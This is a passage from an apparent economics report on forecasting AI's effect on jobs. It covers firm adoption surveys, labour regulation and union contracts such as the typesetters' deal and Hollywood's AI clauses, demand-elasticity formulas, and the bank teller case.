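Larger firms appear to be keeping their lead over smaller ones in using AI. In a survey of US firms, AI use rose from December 2025 to May 2026 among those with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey to August 2026 and shows about a fifth of the smallest firms using AI, compared with more than a third of the largest.

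Firms' own plans are another useful predictor over short periods. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent of US firms said they would use AI within six months, and adoption in June was in line with that. But the firms that adopted may not be the ones that planned to, so this is better evidence for the overall pace of adoption than for which firms adopt first.

The Danish data suggest that digital records and software matter at least as much as firm size. Pulito and colleagues scored firms by how much of the information in six business functions they stored digitally. Firms one standard deviation higher on this score were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to use "core AI", a category separate from generative AI that covers machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition. Firms with 10 per cent more employees were only about 0.5 points more likely to use it. At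 that rate, a firm would need roughly five to seven times as many employees to match the 8 to 10 point difference. However, firms reported their digital storage in the same survey as their AI use, so part of this link may come from firms that digitised their records to use AI. Employee numbers, by contrast, came from official registers for 2022, before the surveys.

The raw Danish figures on firm size seem to contradict these estimates. About 40 per cent of the smallest firms used core AI, compared with about 20 per cent of those with more than 100 employees. Yet the average adopter had 63 employees and the average non-adopter 25. Both can be true only if the few large adopters were very large. Pulito and colleagues suggest that small technology start-ups and consultancies may explain the high rate among the smallest firms. This is one more reason to split employers by industry as well as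 size.

Staff education also predicted adoption, but differently for each kind of AI. Firms with more graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) were more likely to use core AI, though this result weakened after controlling for the shares of women and immigrants on the staff. Firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. A forecaster who assumed from earlier AI that firms with many engineers adopt first would have focused on machinery makers and overlooked law firms and advertising agencies.

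German data are consistent with this. In *Adoption of AI by Firms*, Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025) estimated how several firm characteristics were related to AI use among 4,972 firms in 2025.

| Difference between otherwise similar firms | Any AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many employees | +4 points | +5 points |
| 10 points more graduates on the staff | +2 points | +3 points |
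| Continuous research and development, compared with no innovation | +34 points | +35 points |

Continuous research is by far the strongest predictor of whether a firm adopts, and a firm without it would need well over a hundred times the staff to be equally likely to adopt. To apply this to an occupation, a forecaster would need to know what share of its members work in firms that do continuous research, and many will work in offices and shops that do none.

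Employer size matters slightly more for generative AI, which is odd because the technology costs so little to start using. This may be partly due to the survey question. Suppose each worker has a 5 per cent chance of using a chatbot, whatever the size of the employer. A firm with five workers then has a 23 per cent chance of having at least one user, and a firm with 50 has a 92 per cent chance. If managers answer yes whenever they know of a user, large firms will appear to adopt more even if their workers are no more likely to use it.

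Surveys of workers avoid this problem. *From Exposure to Adoption* tested whether working in an exposed occupation raised AI use more in workplaces with more than 100 workers. One standard deviation of extra exposure raised the chance of use by 2.4 percentage points more in large workplaces than in small ones. After allowing for education, the kind of tasks and workers' say in decisions, the difference fell to 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.9, so it could easily be zero. The result doesn't rule out an effect of firm size, because a large firm can have small workplaces, such as bank branches. But it suggests that workplace size is a weak guide to whether individual workers use AI.

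### Official adoption and use that workers start

Firms and workers can adopt AI separately. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 per cent of US firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms. Therefore, in at least 5 per cent of firms, workers used AI although the firm hadn't officially adopted it. The true share must be higher, because some firms had adopted AI but their workers didn't use it for tasks.

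The gap looks much larger when firm surveys are compared with worker surveys. In US finance, about 30 per cent of firms reported using AI in late 2025, while 63 per cent of workers did. Much of that difference could arise because large firms adopt more and employ most of the workers, so they count for more in a survey of workers than in a survey of firms. Employers also influence workers' unofficial use of AI. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use in Europe and the US was closely related to management practices and to whether firms encouraged it.

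Official adoption is a better measure for forecasting displacement than workers' use of AI. In the Census survey, 2 per cent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. These cuts were more common among firms that had adopted AI in more business functions and had invested more in changing their operations. Once the analysis accounted for both, workers' use of AI had no significant link with job cuts. However, the survey relies on firms' own accounts of why they cut jobs, and some may prefer not to mention AI.

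### Why early adopters may be hiring

A firm that adopts new technology can end up with more staff if lower costs bring in enough extra business. Most firms in the 2016–2018 survey said new technology had not changed their number of employees, and the rest were split between increases and decreases.

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for generative AI. It matches payments made through Ramp to workforce records that Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles, covering 21,559 US firms. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Heavy adopters were the top third of adopters by AI spending per employee in those months. Over the 24 months after adoption, their headcount was on average 10.2 per cent higher than that of similar firms that had not yet adopted.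 Entry-level headcount rose by 12 per cent and customer service headcount by about 6 per cent. The other adopters showed no detectable change.

AI probably did not cause all of this growth. Heavy adopters initially spent about $34 a month per employee on AI, or 0.3 per cent of their average salary, yet by month 18 the estimated gap in headcount was about 32 per cent. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire people at the same time. Adopters were already growing faster than firms that never adopted, so Kharazian and colleagues compared them with later adopters. Even then, heavy adopters' headcount differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, when chance alone would produce about one such month in 20. The analysis also drops any month in which a firm has fewer than five employees or spends less than $5,000 through Ramp,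 so a firm that collapses disappears from the data.

The result also covers few workers. Heavy adopters had 27 employees on average, while other adopters had 193, so the heavy adopters employed only about 5 per cent of the adopters' staff. When Kharazian and colleagues split the sample by sector, the gain was statistically significant only in information, which includes software and media companies, so an insurer's call centre may respond quite differently.

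Other studies of adopters have found different effects on employment. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the US. To reduce the selection problem, they predicted European firms' adoption from that of similar American firms. At the firms that used it, AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent and did not reduce employment. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by contrast, found that US manufacturers shed workers in the short run after adopting AI for production.

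None of these results shows what happened to the adopters' competitors. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that firms that automate may grow at the expense of firms that don't, and cite studies of robots in French and Spanish manufacturing. The following example shows how this could happen in an invented market with two firms, each of which starts with 100 workers and sells 100 units.

| | Units sold afterwards | Workers per unit | Workers | Change |
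|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 150 | 0.7 | 105 | +5% |
| Competitor | 60 | 1.0 | 60 | −40% |
| Both | 210 | | 165 | −17.5% |

A researcher who looked only at the adopter would conclude that automation created jobs. Comparing the adopter with its competitor would make the benefit look even larger, because the competitor's job losses would widen the gap between them. The same error could affect the Ramp study wherever its comparison firms compete with the adopters. Measuring total employment across an industry or local market avoids this error. Several robot studies that did so, including the French one, found negative effects on employment, and another found no overall gain.

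## Allowing for regulation, licences and union contracts

Two employers with the same staff, software and costs may adopt AI years apart if a law or union contract binds only one of them. Some of these rules protect current workers without preserving the occupation.

| Kind of rule | Effect on adoption | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A law reserves a task for a licensed person | Blocks it for that task | Protects current and future workers, if customers keep coming to them |
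| A law or contract makes dismissal costly | Often delays it | Protects current workers while hiring stops |
| A payer changes what it pays an employer for | Speeds it up or delays it | Depends on whether labour becomes dearer relative to machines |
| A contract restricts use of the technology | Delays it until the contract changes | Protects the union's members until then |

### Typesetters and cinema musicians

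New York's newspaper typesetters, who used Linotype machines to cast each line of a story in metal, first had a contract that restricted machines and later traded it for one that protected their jobs. According to Freeman (2021), in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, their union had a virtual veto over automation at the city's daily papers, where even the foremen were members. After the Second World War, publishers in other cities faced bitter strikes over the new equipment they brought in, a fight New York's publishers mostly avoided.

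By the early 1960s, New York's newspapers wanted to run Linotypes from punched tape and to set type by photography and computer. The printers went on strike in December 1962 and stayed out for 114 days. The settlement strictly limited the use of tape, banned layoffs caused by it and gave the printers a share of the savings. Time's *Unions* reported that the New York Post gave up a typesetting computer when the union demanded half of the wages it would save.

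In 1974, after an 18-day lockout at the Daily News, the printers' union signed an eleven-year contract with that paper and the Times. It guaranteed lifetime jobs to 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. In return, the publishers could automate without limit and leave vacancies unfilled. They also offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire. Time's *The Press* reported that members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41. The Times produced its last Linotype issue four years later.

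Printers at the Washington Post won a similar guarantee in 1974, but their numbers still fell. *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003), from the American Postal Workers Union (APWU), gives about 1,000 printers before the deal, 800 after a first round of buyouts and 500 by October 1980. The last ones left after 2000. A guarantee of this kind can be honoured for every worker while the occupation disappears.

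Cinema musicians got no such promise. Most cinemas in the 1920s employed between one and seven of them to accompany silent films, and sound films came with their own music. Sound equipment spread from 1,300 US cinemas at the start of 1929 to 13,128 two years later, about 60 per cent of the total. The number of musicians who paid a union levy on theatre earnings fell by half, from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 9,795 in 1930–31, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Monthly Labor Review (1931). The Depression had begun by then but is unlikely to be the main cause, because cinema attendance had grown. *Musicians vs. the Talkies*, by the New York musicians' union Local 802 AFM, puts it at 50 million a week in 1926 and 90 million in 1930.

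The musicians petitioned studios and picketed cinemas, and in May 1929 the San Francisco union sued to stop cinemas from using sound equipment unless they also employed musicians. The suit failed, as *The Birth of the Talkies* recounts. The national union also advertised in about 600 newspapers, and one advertisement showed a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog, according to Time's *Music*.

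The two unions differed mainly in whether a strike could halt the business. In 1962 a New York newspaper couldn't come out without printers, and its publisher couldn't recover the lost sales later by selling old news. The printers also had the support of nine allied unions and generous strike pay, partly funded by a levy on fellow members across the country. A cinema with sound equipment could show its film without musicians, and because the recording came from Hollywood, a picket in St. Louis couldn't interrupt the supply of music.

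Projectionists in the same cinemas benefited from the arrival of sound. Someone still had to run the machine, and most cinemas with a union agreement now used two licensed operators instead of a man and a boy. Membership of their union, which also covered stagehands, rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the whole increase to projectionists.

The printers' power was also fading by 1974. History of Information quotes an account in which the Daily News found it could print two million papers a day while all the printers were on strike. The printers may still have won the guarantee because it was a good bargain for the publishers, who had to pay a shrinking group of workers for a limited time and could keep the savings permanently.

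Comparing how fast occupations declined under different kinds of protection gives some idea of what such deals achieve. The figures for dockers and lift operators come from Freeman.

| Occupation | Protection | Employment | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema musicians, US | None that held | 19,780 → 9,795 in 2 years | 30% |
| Printers, Washington Post | Lifetime job guarantee, buyouts | 1,000 → 500 in 6 years | 11% |
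| Dockers, port of New York, from 1970 | 1,600 hours' pay a year guaranteed | 21,600 → 13,100 in 10 years | 5% |
| Lift operators, New York, from 1950 | Some severance pay, pensions and retraining | 24,000 → 11,000 in 20 years | 4% |

Lift operators had weaker protection than the printers but declined more slowly, perhaps because landlords had to convert the city's lifts building by building. A slow decline is therefore poor evidence that a contract is protecting jobs, since it could just as easily reflect the high cost of integrating new technology.

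### Dismissal rules and payment rules

Dismissal rules should slow AI adoption, because an employer that can't dismiss staff has to wait for its savings. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this for 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They scored each country's rules on hiring and firing and multiplied the score by the industry's staff turnover in the United States, assuming that strict rules matter most where turnover is high. Where this product was one standard deviation higher, the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI was 0.54 standard deviations lower (standard error 0.17), and a broader index of AI use was 0.49 lower. The share of firms using no AI at all did not change significantly, so strict rules seem to limit how deeply firms adopt AI more than whether they try it.

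The estimate is probably larger than the effect most industries would experience. Cette and colleagues control for each country's and each industry's average adoption, and these controls also absorb much of the variation in the product of country strictness and industry turnover. The remaining variation comes from comparing high-turnover and low-turnover industries in strict and lenient countries, where differences of a full standard deviation must be rare. The design also can't show whether a strict country adopts less overall.

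The effect shows up in industries with high turnover, which is a little surprising. If people often leave by choice, an employer can shrink its staff without dismissing anyone, so strict rules on dismissal should matter less. The result makes more sense if turnover mostly comes from employers replacing workers. A forecaster applying it to an occupation should therefore separate resignations from dismissals.

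Legal uncertainty seems mainly to delay the use of AI. Averaged over 2021 to 2024, use of several kinds of AI was lower in industries where more firms worried about the law, privacy or ethics. By 2025 that link had disappeared, and a lack of skills, data or compatible systems predicted low use instead.

*Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) studied 19 Western countries from 2006 to 2016 and found fewer industrial robots where the law protected workers more strongly against dismissal. But *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2022), which used data on more than 20,000 European establishments, found that robots were more common in workplaces with employee representatives. Representatives may make staff more willing to accept new machines by negotiating retraining, or employers may automate to weaken the representatives. In either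 case, a forecaster shouldn't assume that a works council will keep machines out.

The best-known evidence on payment rules comes from American hospitals. Until 1983 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, reimbursed hospitals for a share of whatever they spent. It then switched to a fixed price for each diagnosis, but kept reimbursing equipment costs for some years. Suppose half of a hospital's patients were on Medicare. Before the change, $20 of nursing and $20 of equipment each cost the hospital $10 after reimbursement. Afterwards the nursing cost the full $20 and the equipment still cost $10, so labour had become twice as expensive relative to equipment even though wages had not changed.

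Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2008), in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*, studied Medicare's 1983 payment reform by comparing hospitals that had relied more and less on Medicare. The reform raised the ratio of capital to labour by about 10 per cent at a hospital with an average share of Medicare patients. Hospitals also used less labour and adopted more new medical technology. The reform didn't mention jobs or machines, so a forecaster who looked only for laws about automation would have missed it.

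How a firm charges can also affect its incentive to use AI. If AI halves the hours a job takes, a law firm that bills by the hour loses income, while a translation agency that charges by the word keeps the saving.

### Hollywood's contracts

US screenwriters reached an agreement with the major studios in 2023 after a 148-day strike. A studio may not count AI output as a writer's work or make a writer use AI. It must also disclose any AI use in material it gives writers, as The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* notes. A studio may still use AI to generate an outline and hire someone to rewrite it. A separate clause sets minimum staffing for television writers' rooms. This may protect more jobs than the AI clauses because it applies even if every writer uses a chatbot.

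The 2026 successor agreement runs until May 2030 and keeps the earlier AI protections. The writers' union lists one addition (WGA, 2026): a studio must notify the union if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the union can ask to discuss payment. The union had wanted guaranteed pay for such use but didn't get it, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). The studios failed to loosen the staffing minimums.

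For actors, the main distinction is between a digital replica, which copies a real performer, and a "synthetic", an invented figure that looks human. The 2023 agreement generally required consent for replicas, but producers could use one to dub an actor into another language without asking. They could also use a synthetic after notifying the union and bargaining over it. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes. Dubbing with a replica will need consent for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027. Producers also state that they don't intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", including by comparison with a replica. If they break these terms, the union can seek damages above what an actor would have earned.

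The contract doesn't ban synthetic performers. It doesn't define "significant additional value", and the studios refused to pay a fee equal to an actor's wage for each synthetic performer, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. The union's chief negotiator expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month. That delay is short, so the main deterrent is the risk of damages.

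The definitions leave other gaps. A computer-generated figure voiced by a person doesn't count as a synthetic. A producer must notify the actors' union about AI training only when an outside company pays it for a licence to train a publicly available system, so a studio doesn't have to notify the union when it trains its own private model on its own films. Both unions' contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and only for covered work, so neither protects advertising copywriters or book illustrators.

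Actors in advertisements have a price rule instead. Under a 2025 contract, a client that uses a replica to generate a performance pays 1.5 times the session fee, according to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. If the session fee were $800, the client would pay $1,200 for the replica and would have to save more than $400 on studio time, travel or other costs for the replica to be cheaper. A forecaster can enter this as a higher AI fee in the break-even calculation.

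### Therapy, sign-off and copyright

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Nobody may offer AI therapy to the public there, and therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Therapists may still use it for paperwork and, with the client's written consent, to transcribe sessions. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. It therefore does little to stop lonely people from confiding in a general chatbot, and therapists could lose clients that way. Utah passed a weaker law the same year, which lets mental health chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI and follow limits on advertising and the use of personal data.

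A requirement for human sign-off lets an employer adopt AI but limits the labour it can save. A 2024 federal rule, for example, requires US health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. If translating a page takes an hour and reviewing it takes 20 minutes, the work can still shrink by two thirds. In general,

largest possible labour saving = 1 − (review time ÷ original time)

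The rule does nothing for translators of hotel websites or marketing brochures.

A requirement to keep a person on duty can eliminate the savings from automation. When New York's transit authority tested a driverless subway train in the early 1960s, its agreement with the union required a driver on board. Freeman reports that the authority found the savings disappointing and eventually dropped the idea, though he doesn't say how much the driver requirement contributed.

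US copyright law denies protection to work without a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), but it doesn't forbid the use of AI. In February 2023, the Copyright Office had already applied this principle to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures made by the image generator Midjourney, protecting the text and the arrangement of the pages but not the individual pictures. A film studio that wants to own a character therefore has good reason to keep paying an illustrator, while a blogger who needs a picture for one post can usually ignore the risk that others will copy it. Copyright law is likely to protect staff illustrators at large studios from displacement more than freelancers with small clients.

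### Coding a rule as a delay or a cap

If a forecaster simply marks an occupation as "protected", a rule that expires next year gets the same weight as a permanent one. The diffusion curve can take two separate numbers instead. Let d be the delay in years, and let c be the share of the normal ceiling that adoption can still reach. Then

share adopted in year t = c × K ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (t − m − d)))

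where K, b and m are the ceiling, speed and midpoint that would apply without the rule. The cap depends on how much work the rule covers:

c = 1 − (share of the occupation's work covered × share of covered work blocked)

If a law covers half of an occupation's work and blocks AI in 80 per cent of that half, then c = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The table shows how this cap and, separately, a two-year delay would affect an invented occupation with a ceiling of 80 per cent, a speed of 1 and a midpoint in year 3.

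| Year | No rule | Two-year delay | Cap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 4% | 13% |
| 4 | 58% | 22% | 35% |
| 6 | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| 10 | 80% | 79% | 48% |

The delay offers more protection than the cap in year 4 but less in year 6, so the ranking of two occupations can depend on how many years ahead the forecast extends.

Past cases help to estimate how long these protections delay automation. New York's publishers sought unrestricted rights to automate typesetting in 1962 and got them in 1974, which suggests a delay of up to 12 years. The true figure is probably lower, because the equipment available in 1962 was less capable than in 1974. The delay for the cinema musicians was close to zero.

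Dismissal rules can delay job losses even after an employer has adopted AI, so a forecast also has to account for staff turnover. If a share a of the staff leaves each year and nobody replaces them, the share remaining after t years is (1 − a)^t. If AI saves a fifth of the labour and 5 per cent of staff leave each year, the employer needs more than four years to shrink its staff by a fifth. At the 40 per cent annual turnover that AT&T's operators sometimes reached, it would need about five months. Job guarantees therefore do little to preserve the size of an occupation that people leave quickly.

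In a forecast dated early 2023, the delay and the cap can reflect only what people knew then. They knew that the screenwriters' contract was due to expire that May and that a strike would stop new scripts, but not what terms the union would win. A forecaster who gave the union an even chance of winning a two-year delay would average the first two columns of the table, which gives 40 per cent adoption in year 4. The forecast would include Illinois's existing licences for therapists but not its therapy law, which came later.

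## Estimating whether adoption means fewer jobs

An employer that has adopted AI needs less labour for each unit of output, but it may not need fewer people. Cheaper output can attract more buyers, and workers can move to tasks that AI can't do. Employment can therefore change very differently in two occupations with the same adoption rate.

### From labour saved to jobs lost

At the online shop described earlier, the labour needed changed by a factor of (1 − s) × (1 + g), where s was the fall in labour per query and g the growth in queries. Demand elasticity gives a way to estimate g. Suppose the occupation's wages are a share m of the cost of each unit of output. If AI saves a share s of that labour, the unit cost falls by m × s. If the seller passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by the same proportion, and

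employment afterwards ÷ employment before = (1 − s) × (1 − ms)^(−ε)

where ε is the demand elasticity.

A hypothetical company subtitles videos for $10 a minute, of which $6 goes to its subtitlers, so m = 0.6. AI cuts the labour needed per minute of video by 30 per cent, and the price falls to $8.20. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers order 10 per cent more subtitles and employment falls by 23 per cent. If it is 2, they order 49 per cent more and employment rises by 4 per cent.

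Employment stays the same when the elasticity is ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(1 − ms), where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows this elasticity for different values of the occupation's share of costs when AI saves 30 per cent of the labour.

| Wages as a share of cost | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −28% | −26% | −21% | 5.8 |
| 60% | −23% | −15% | +4% | 1.8 |
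| 100% | −16% | 0% | +43% | 1.0 |

Under the simpler rule in Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), automation adds jobs if the elasticity is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1. Labour is the only cost in his model, so it corresponds to the bottom row. For most occupations, the elasticity at which automation starts to add jobs is higher than 1.

A forecaster must measure m and ε for the same output. An illustrator's fee might be 2 per cent of the cost of a magazine, so cheaper illustration would hardly change the cover price or the number of copies sold. But the publisher might commission more pictures for each issue. To account for those extra pictures, the forecaster should treat the picture as the output, which puts m close to 1, and use the publisher's elasticity of demand for pictures as ε.

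The formula assumes that the AI costs nothing, that sellers keep none of the saving, and that wages and quality stay the same, which together raise its employment estimate. At an elasticity of 2, an AI fee equal to 5 per cent of the old unit cost turns the subtitlers' 4 per cent employment gain into a loss of about 8 per cent. If instead the company passes on only half the saving, their employment falls by 15 per cent. The formula also assumes that every seller has adopted AI. If adopters produce only half the output, the average s for the market is about 0.15.

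Experiments give a rough estimate of s, the share of labour saved per unit of output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual productivity gain at 15 to 30 per cent in real workplaces and 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies. If these gains mean more output per hour, a 30 per cent gain cuts the labour per unit to 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77 per cent, so s is 0.23. A 15 per cent gain gives 0.13. These studies measure particular tasks, so if such tasks fill only half the working week, s is about half as large.

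*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a simulation in which unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity was 1.5, but by only 0.7 points when it was 4. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in both cases. At 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for 13 of the roughly 22 jobs lost and layoffs for the rest. The simulation can't show which elasticity is realistic, but it suggests that a value somewhat above 1 may not be enough to protect jobs.

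### Bank tellers

Economists often use bank tellers to show that automation can leave employment intact. Cash machines took over two of the tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. According to Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent more of their time building relationships with customers and selling them financial services.

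Multiplying the two changes gives 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93, so urban branches had about 7 per cent fewer tellers in total in 2004 than in 1988. But according to the economics blog Econlife (2015), the national number of tellers rose slightly over a similar period, from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000.

Cash machines and deregulation both contributed to the new branches. The Richmond Fed notes that deregulation from the mid-1980s let banks operate statewide and across state lines, and the economist David Autor credits it with encouraging branch growth. If deregulation accounted for half of the increase in urban branches, cash machines alone would have cut urban teller jobs by about 21 per cent (0.65 × 1.215 = 0.79). A forecaster who attributed all of the growth to cheaper branches would overestimate the elasticity of demand.

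The lesson from this case also depends on when the data end. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 526,750 tellers in 2002. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* gives 607,960, and the editions for May 2011 and May 2022 give 544,150 and 352,440.

| Last year of data | Tellers | Change since 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | +5% |
| 2007 | 607,960 | +22% |
| 2011 | 544,150 | +9% |
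| 2022 | 352,440 | −30% |

Someone studying bank tellers in 2007 could have concluded that automation creates jobs, but by 2022 could have concluded that it destroys them after a delay. The starting date also matters, because the University of Michigan puts the number of tellers in 1970, at the beginning of the cash machine era, at just under 300,000, which is still fewer than in 2022.

Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the later decline in teller jobs to banking apps. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but apps removed the need for customers to visit them. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, reports that 36 per cent of customers used branches as their main way of banking in 2007, but only 9 per cent in 2025. He adds that a 2000 law that gave electronic signatures the same force as ink ones helped make fully digital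 banking possible.

Branch closures explain little of the decline in teller jobs. FRED's *Geographical Outreach*, a data series on commercial banks, shows that the number of branches fell by 7 per cent, from 75,868 in 2007 to 70,265 in 2022. The number of tellers fell by 42 per cent over the same period. If the number of tellers per branch had stayed at its 2007 level, the closures would have removed about 45,000 jobs, but about 255,000 disappeared. Banks must therefore have cut most of these jobs by employing fewer tellers in the branches they kept, as one would expect if fewer customers were coming in.

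The start of the decline is less certain. The Bureau's count fell by about 10 per cent between 2007 and 2011, during a financial crisis, while banks were still adding branches and before most customers could have used a banking app. Oks counts only full-time tellers and finds that their number did not decline until after 2010, then fell from 332,000 to 164,000 by 2022.

The employment formula can describe the effect of cash machines because they lowered the cost of a service customers still wanted. Mobile banking, however, reduced the number of branch visits customers wanted at any given price. To account for such a drop in demand, a forecaster can multiply the formula's result by (1 − r), where r is the share of demand that moves to a substitute requiring no workers from the occupation. If 40 per cent of the subtitling company's customers start generating their own subtitles, the 4 per cent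 employment gain at an elasticity of 2 becomes a 38 per cent loss. Generative AI makes such substitutes common because clients can use it to make a picture or a draft themselves.

Schickling thinks AI is still in its "ATM phase", automating separate tasks while the organisation of work stays largely the same. He may be right, but employment figures are a poor way to tell. Of the years in the table, 2007 had the most tellers, just before mobile banking arrived. A better early sign would be the share of customers who can get what they want without the worker.

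### Average and concentrated exposure

A job can also survive if its workers shift their time to different tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, examined this with data on AI use inside US companies. Like Liu and colleagues in their study of past technologies, they measured the average exposure of an occupation's tasks and how far that exposure is concentrated in a few of them. In their model, higher average exposure shrinks an occupation within a firm, but greater concentration offsets part of the loss. AI can also make the firm grow, which raises its demand for all occupations.

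In their simplest form, the two measures of exposure are

average exposure = sum of (task weight × task exposure)

concentration = sum of (task weight × (task exposure − average exposure)²)

where the weights add up to 1. Two invented occupations, catalogue writers and event coordinators, each have five tasks that take a day a week. AI can do 40 per cent of every task in catalogue writing. In event coordination it can do two tasks completely, drafting invitations and compiling guest lists, but can't visit venues, negotiate with suppliers or run the event. Average exposure is 0.4 in both. Concentration is 0 for the writers and (2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) ÷ 5 = 0.24 for the coordinators.

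The coordinators can spend the two days they save on venues and suppliers, but this protects their jobs only if the employer wants more or better events. If it wants the same events as before, six coordinators can do the work of ten, just as six writers can.

To measure exposure, Hampole and colleagues used online professional profiles to find employees who build AI systems for their own companies. They used a language model to extract more than a million uses of AI from the job descriptions, then matched these to tasks in O\*NET. Because companies may choose to automate jobs that are already shrinking or hard to fill, the researchers also needed something that affected AI use but was unrelated to those choices. They used the universities where each company had recruited between 2005 and 2009. Companies could adopt AI more cheaply if many later graduates of those universities went into AI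 work.

With this method, an occupation one standard deviation higher in average exposure lost about 14.5 per cent of its share of the company's employment over five years. Exposure that was one standard deviation more concentrated raised that share by about 7.5 per cent. Telemarketers and sales managers had similar average exposure to AI that automates customer service, but the sales managers' exposure was more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

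The size of the offset is uncertain. In simpler comparisons that didn't use the university data, extra concentration added only 1.3 to 1.9 per cent, while average exposure subtracted 5.7 to 8.7 per cent. Hampole and colleagues attribute the smaller estimates to errors in measuring exposure. Average exposure and concentration also have a correlation of about 0.67, which makes their effects harder to separate.

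Growth at companies that used AI offset much of the remaining loss. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use raised a company's total employment by 6.8 percentage points over five years. Legal occupations gained 7.6 per cent relative to the average, partly because their employers grew. Although AI could do little of the work in food preparation, employment there fell 4.6 per cent, largely because employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

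Forecasters shouldn't apply these results to generative AI occupation by occupation, because the data cover listed companies from 2014 to 2023, when AI mostly meant systems for tasks such as forecasting sales or detecting fraud. Legal work, for example, had low exposure to those systems, but language models can read and draft documents. The growth effect also may not last. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that firms more exposed to AI agents had slower growth in job postings in all five broad occupation groups. Firms with exposure one standard deviation higher had 1.6 per cent lower growth over six months in postings for sales and office jobs, and 0.6 per cent lower growth in postings for construction, maintenance and similar work. These are associations, and postings are a weaker measure than employment, but the results show no sign that growth is protecting jobs at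 those firms.

Concentration is also hard to calculate from published exposure scores. If raters mark each task as simply exposed or unexposed, concentration equals average exposure × (1 − average exposure), so it adds no information beyond the average. To get a useful measure, forecasters need an estimate of how much of each task AI can do.

### The work left over

Concentration measures how unevenly AI affects an occupation's tasks, but an employer also cares which tasks are left. Levanon, a labour economist, argues that the important question is what remains of a job after AI takes over the codifiable work, which can be specified in advance and checked afterwards. Little remains of a records clerk's job. If AI took over the same share of a manager's tasks, the manager would still have to make decisions, persuade people and answer for the results. Levanon points out that accountability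 comes with a position, so it doesn't appear on a list of tasks.

He compared two widely used exposure measures with employment growth from 2023 to 2025 in 29 groups of white-collar occupations, after adjusting for growth or decline in their industries. If high exposure led to job losses, the correlations should have been clearly negative. The correlation with growth was +0.05 for the scores of Eloundou and colleagues and +0.28 for another index. The scores therefore did not predict which groups fared worse, but with only 29 groups, even the larger correlation could easily be due to chance, so the comparison does not show that exposure protects jobs.

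Levanon's own explanation has had an easier test, because he proposed it after seeing which occupations had shrunk. Secretaries, for instance, did better than before. He suggests that earlier software had already removed their codifiable tasks, but concedes that he came to this view after the fact. He also says his method can't separate the effects of AI from those of other technology or the general slowdown in white-collar hiring. A fairer test will be whether claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators start losing jobs within two to three years, as he expects.

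*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) states the argument more formally by dividing work into producing an output and judging whether it is correct and fit for use. In its example, production is 75 per cent of human labour in one occupation and 57 per cent in another. If AI reduces the labour needed for production by 10 per cent, total labour falls by 7.5 per cent in the first and 5.7 per cent in the second. This calculation holds output constant, so 0.075 and 0.057 can be used as s in the employment formula.

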